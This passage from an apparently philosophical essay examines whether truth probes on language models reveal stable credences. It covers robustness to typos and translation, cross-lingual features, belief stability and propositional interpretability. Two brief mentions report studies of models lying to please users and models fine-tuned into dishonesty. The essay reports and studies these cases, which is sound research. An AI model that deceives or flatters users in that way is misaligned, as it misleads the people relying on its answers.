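| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1. The slopes are therefore more useful for comparing cases than for calculating how much AUC a model lost.

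When the researchers kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form, the AUC started higher but fell at least as steeply, so ignorance of the answers doesn't explain the fall. Unfamiliarity with the subject doesn't explain it either, since topics with lower perplexity were not reliably more robust. History was among the most fragile subjects, possibly because its questions are long.

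Typos, punctuation changes and Yoda's word order lowered the AUC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Translation lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the two probes, but it made P(True) less accurate. This fits the view that the earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes. The vectors for negated sentences contained information about whether the sentences were true, but the model made less use of it in its answers.

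### Why dependence on familiarity is awkward

Of the theories of content compared earlier, only the one that attaches credences to token sequences implies that a typo in a verb changes the object of credence. On all the others, an internal state that reflected the object of credence should stay the same after the typo. Sententialists can accept that the state changes after translation, but they can't explain a change after a typo any better than anyone else.

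Lower confidence alone can't explain the fall in AUC. Suppose typos moved every true statement from 0.9 to 0.6 and every false one from 0.1 to 0.4. The true statements would still score above all the false ones, so the AUC would still be 1. For the AUC to fall, some true statements must score no higher than some false ones.

The result is also a problem for the view that a model has one coarse belief and expresses it unevenly. These probes were applied to vectors computed before the reply, and the distinction between true and false had already weakened there. On the most natural version of the view, the network reaches the same verdict after every wording, and some of that information is lost only as it produces the reply. The result is less of a problem for interpretationism, which doesn't require a single internal state behind each belief.

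A text predictor would naturally track familiarity, so the finding gives some support to people who doubt that the numbers are credences. But the negation results count against the simplest form of that doubt. If the vectors separated true statements from false ones only by how familiar the associations were, a false statement and its true negation would be hard to tell apart.

### Reading, translation and model size

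A model has to work out what a sentence means before it can assess it. Up to five random letter changes can turn a name into a different name or nonsense. A person would also judge such sentences less accurately, even if their beliefs weren't fragile. A researcher could separate failures of understanding from fragile beliefs by asking the model to restore each damaged sentence, then testing the probe only on sentences the model restored correctly.

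Translation didn't raise perplexity, which makes it look like a better test, but translated text could still be harder for a model than its perplexity suggests. Perplexity is an average over tokens, and tokenisers often split foreign words into more pieces. If a word is a single token with a probability of 0.01, its perplexity is 100. If the tokeniser splits it into two pieces with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.5, the word's probability is still 0.01, but its perplexity is only 10.

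Haller and colleagues used machine translation, which may also have changed the truth of some statements. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, give some reason to think mistranslation isn't the whole explanation. They had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and found that models' truthfulness differed less between languages than they had expected. They also judged machine translation good enough to extend the test to other languages. But they assessed the models' answers, and a model can answer well in Spanish even if a probe at one layer does badly.

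In each test, Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original text and kept it for the altered versions. They also read only the last token. Yoda's word order changes which word comes last, and a typo might make the network identify a name later. The information could have moved to another layer or token instead of disappearing.

The effect of model size is also hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slopes with the neural-network probe, but with P(True) its slope on simple statements was flatter than the 8B model's (−0.37 compared with −0.64). A steeper slope also doesn't necessarily mean that a larger model's knowledge is more fragile. The slope is the fall in AUC divided by the rise in perplexity, so it will be steeper if the altered text raises the larger model's perplexity less, even when AUC falls by the same amount.

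A flat slope doesn't prove that a model's knowledge is robust either, because a probe that starts near chance can't get much worse. The researchers therefore left the smallest Llama, whose AUC began at 0.59, out of their comparison of sizes. Gemma-3 4B's slope with the linear probe was 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. This is more likely because the probe didn't work on this model than because the model's knowledge was robust. All ten models are also much smaller and older than the best chatbots.

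### Verdicts that carry over to new sentences

Some probes find a signal that persists across large changes in wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a 2023 study in which Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested them on claims about what Spanish words mean in English. To find out how much wording alone could explain, the paper trains a classifier on the words of the same number statements, with no access to the network. On the Spanish claims, this classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.97 on both the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. The probes must have relied on something other than shared words. The paper found a different pattern in two other transfers, so this result does not represent all three.

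Such a signal also has a limited range. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes worked well across most kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical claims, but failed when the model was lying to please the user. The paper concludes that networks contain some truth directions that apply to many domains and others that apply to few. Models would then partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity, which is all the two expect of real models.

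A trained probe can also depend almost entirely on wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied five models after fine-tuning on wrong answers. An "honesty" direction separated the researchers' two classes almost perfectly on the original questions (AUC of at least 0.9997). On paraphrases of held-out questions, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59, even when only individual words had changed. The result shows that high probe scores can mislead, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary beliefs, because the researchers had created the dishonesty by training on particular questions.

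### Features shared between languages

Other research examines what a network computes without first training a probe for truth. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described in the online Transformer Circuits Thread how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that tend to respond to one thing, such as smallness or the French language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of their diagrams, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three prompts.

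They then tested whether the model used these features. When they replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language it was prompted in. When they instead replaced features for smallness with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. These results roughly meet the standard of use, although the researchers had to make the synonym features six times their natural strength.

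To see whether sharing was common, they compared the sets of features, $A$ and $B$, that were active on a paragraph and on its translation:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Overlap is the number of features active in both versions of a text divided by the number active in at least one. If the English version activates 60 features and the French one 50, with 30 in common, the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. Unrelated paragraphs served as a baseline. The early and late layers were highly specific to each language, while the middle layers shared more features across languages. According to Anthropic's summary, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

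In later, preliminary work at Anthropic, published in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the overlap grows with the length of the text. They compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first, while unrelated last sentences overlapped less than unrelated first ones. They suggest that the model builds a richer understanding as it reads. If so, a representation independent of wording may be weakest for isolated statements like those Haller and colleagues used.

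Shared features don't seem to depend on one language dominating the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations even without a dominant language. English is still a kind of default output language for Claude 3.5 Haiku, though.

This makes it likely that capable models have internal concepts that don't belong to any one language. A model with a shared concept for London and Londres would not be in the position of Kripke's Pierre. But a model could share concepts across languages and still reach different verdicts in them. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could activate the same features for dogs, men and biting, though one is true and the other false. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) defines a more direct measure of shared verdicts, the proportion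 of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in another language. If a model gets 1,000 claims right in English and 850 of those right in Polish, the measure is 0.85. Claims the model gets wrong in English are left out, so making the same mistake in both languages doesn't raise the measure.

### Beliefs that survive other claims

Even if a model's verdict on a claim is steady, its belief might be fragile in another way. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures how well a belief holds up alongside the other claims a model accepts or leaves open. A model might strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make the first belief less secure than it looks.

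Let $X$ be the set of other claims that the model doesn't reject, and let $t$ be the lowest score of any claim that the probe classes as believed. The stability of a belief $P$ is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of claims } x \text{ in } X \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of claims in } X}$$

If the model doesn't reject 200 other claims, and $\Pr(P \mid x)$ stays above the threshold for 176 of those claims $x$, the stability of $P$ is 0.88. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the researchers applied a probe to sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$."

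They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Belief strength alone predicted less than half of the variation in stability. The probe's probabilities were almost never exactly coherent, but making them coherent for a typical pair of claims required changing each probability by only about 2 to 6 percentage points.

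Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of equal strength but different stability, and had a user repeatedly challenge the model about them. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. Most of the differences were small, and in 24 combinations the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The pattern is encouraging, but it would not reliably predict how a particular model will treat a particular claim.

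The measure tests $P$ alongside other claims and never rewords it, but it may still partly pick up effects of wording. The location of one city is usually irrelevant to that of another, so "Given that Oslo is in Norway, Surat is in India" should be as credible as "Surat is in India". If the score drops below the threshold $t$, the added words may have changed the score without weakening any belief. A researcher could test how stable the score is across wordings by replacing the other claims with paraphrases of $P$ and counting how many keep the score above $t$.

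### Inner sentences

Chalmers (2025), *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining an AI system by its attitudes to whole claims, such as believing them or wanting them to be true. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they arise. One entry might record a credence of 0.8 that a certain chess move will win. The entry would be in English, but the sentence would serve only to pick out a proposition, so whoever writes the log doesn't have to assume that the credence attaches to that sentence.

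Current methods do not yet achieve this. Researchers have edited a model so that it says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and advises people to fly there to see it. But the edited model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when prompted for a tower in Rome, and Chalmers notes that "Cheese" and "Fromage" are also treated separately. The reversal experiments found that models similarly store facts in only one direction. Probes need labelled examples, and they read only what is active after a particular prompt. Chalmers distinguishes such active judgements from standing beliefs, which a network would store in its weights. If a probe gives different readings for two wordings, the model could therefore be making two judgements without having a stable belief on the matter.

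But suppose researchers found one internal code that appears after both the active and the passive sentence about Fincher, and that changing it changed the model's answers to both. Sententialism about English sentences would then be wrong about this model. A sententialist could reply that the code is a sentence in an inner language. Since researchers could find and alter this code, they would no longer have to identify inner sentences by the model's outputs alone.

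Whether a model's internal code counts as a sentence depends on how it is built. In work by Feng and colleagues that Chalmers describes, separate probes detect a name, a country and the link between them, and together yield the claim that Greg lives in Italy. If the network can freely recombine these parts, using the same element for Greg in the claim that Greg lives in France, the result resembles a sentence. The code in a network trained on the board game Othello is more like a map. Probes could read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces, and when researchers changed one square's encoding from black to white, its moves suited the altered board. Chalmers holds that a system can have attitudes to propositions without a language of thought, and that sets of possible worlds can give the content of map-like states.

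Double negation could help to distinguish a map from an inner language. A map of the board has one way to show that a square is black, so it can't assign one credence to "the square is black" and another to "it is not the case that the square is not black". An inner language could contain a sentence for each. If a model had fully processed both wordings and its internal states for them still affected its answers differently, inner sentences would explain a difference that contents can't. If equivalent wordings always led to the same internal code, calling that code a sentence would make no difference to which credences the model could have.
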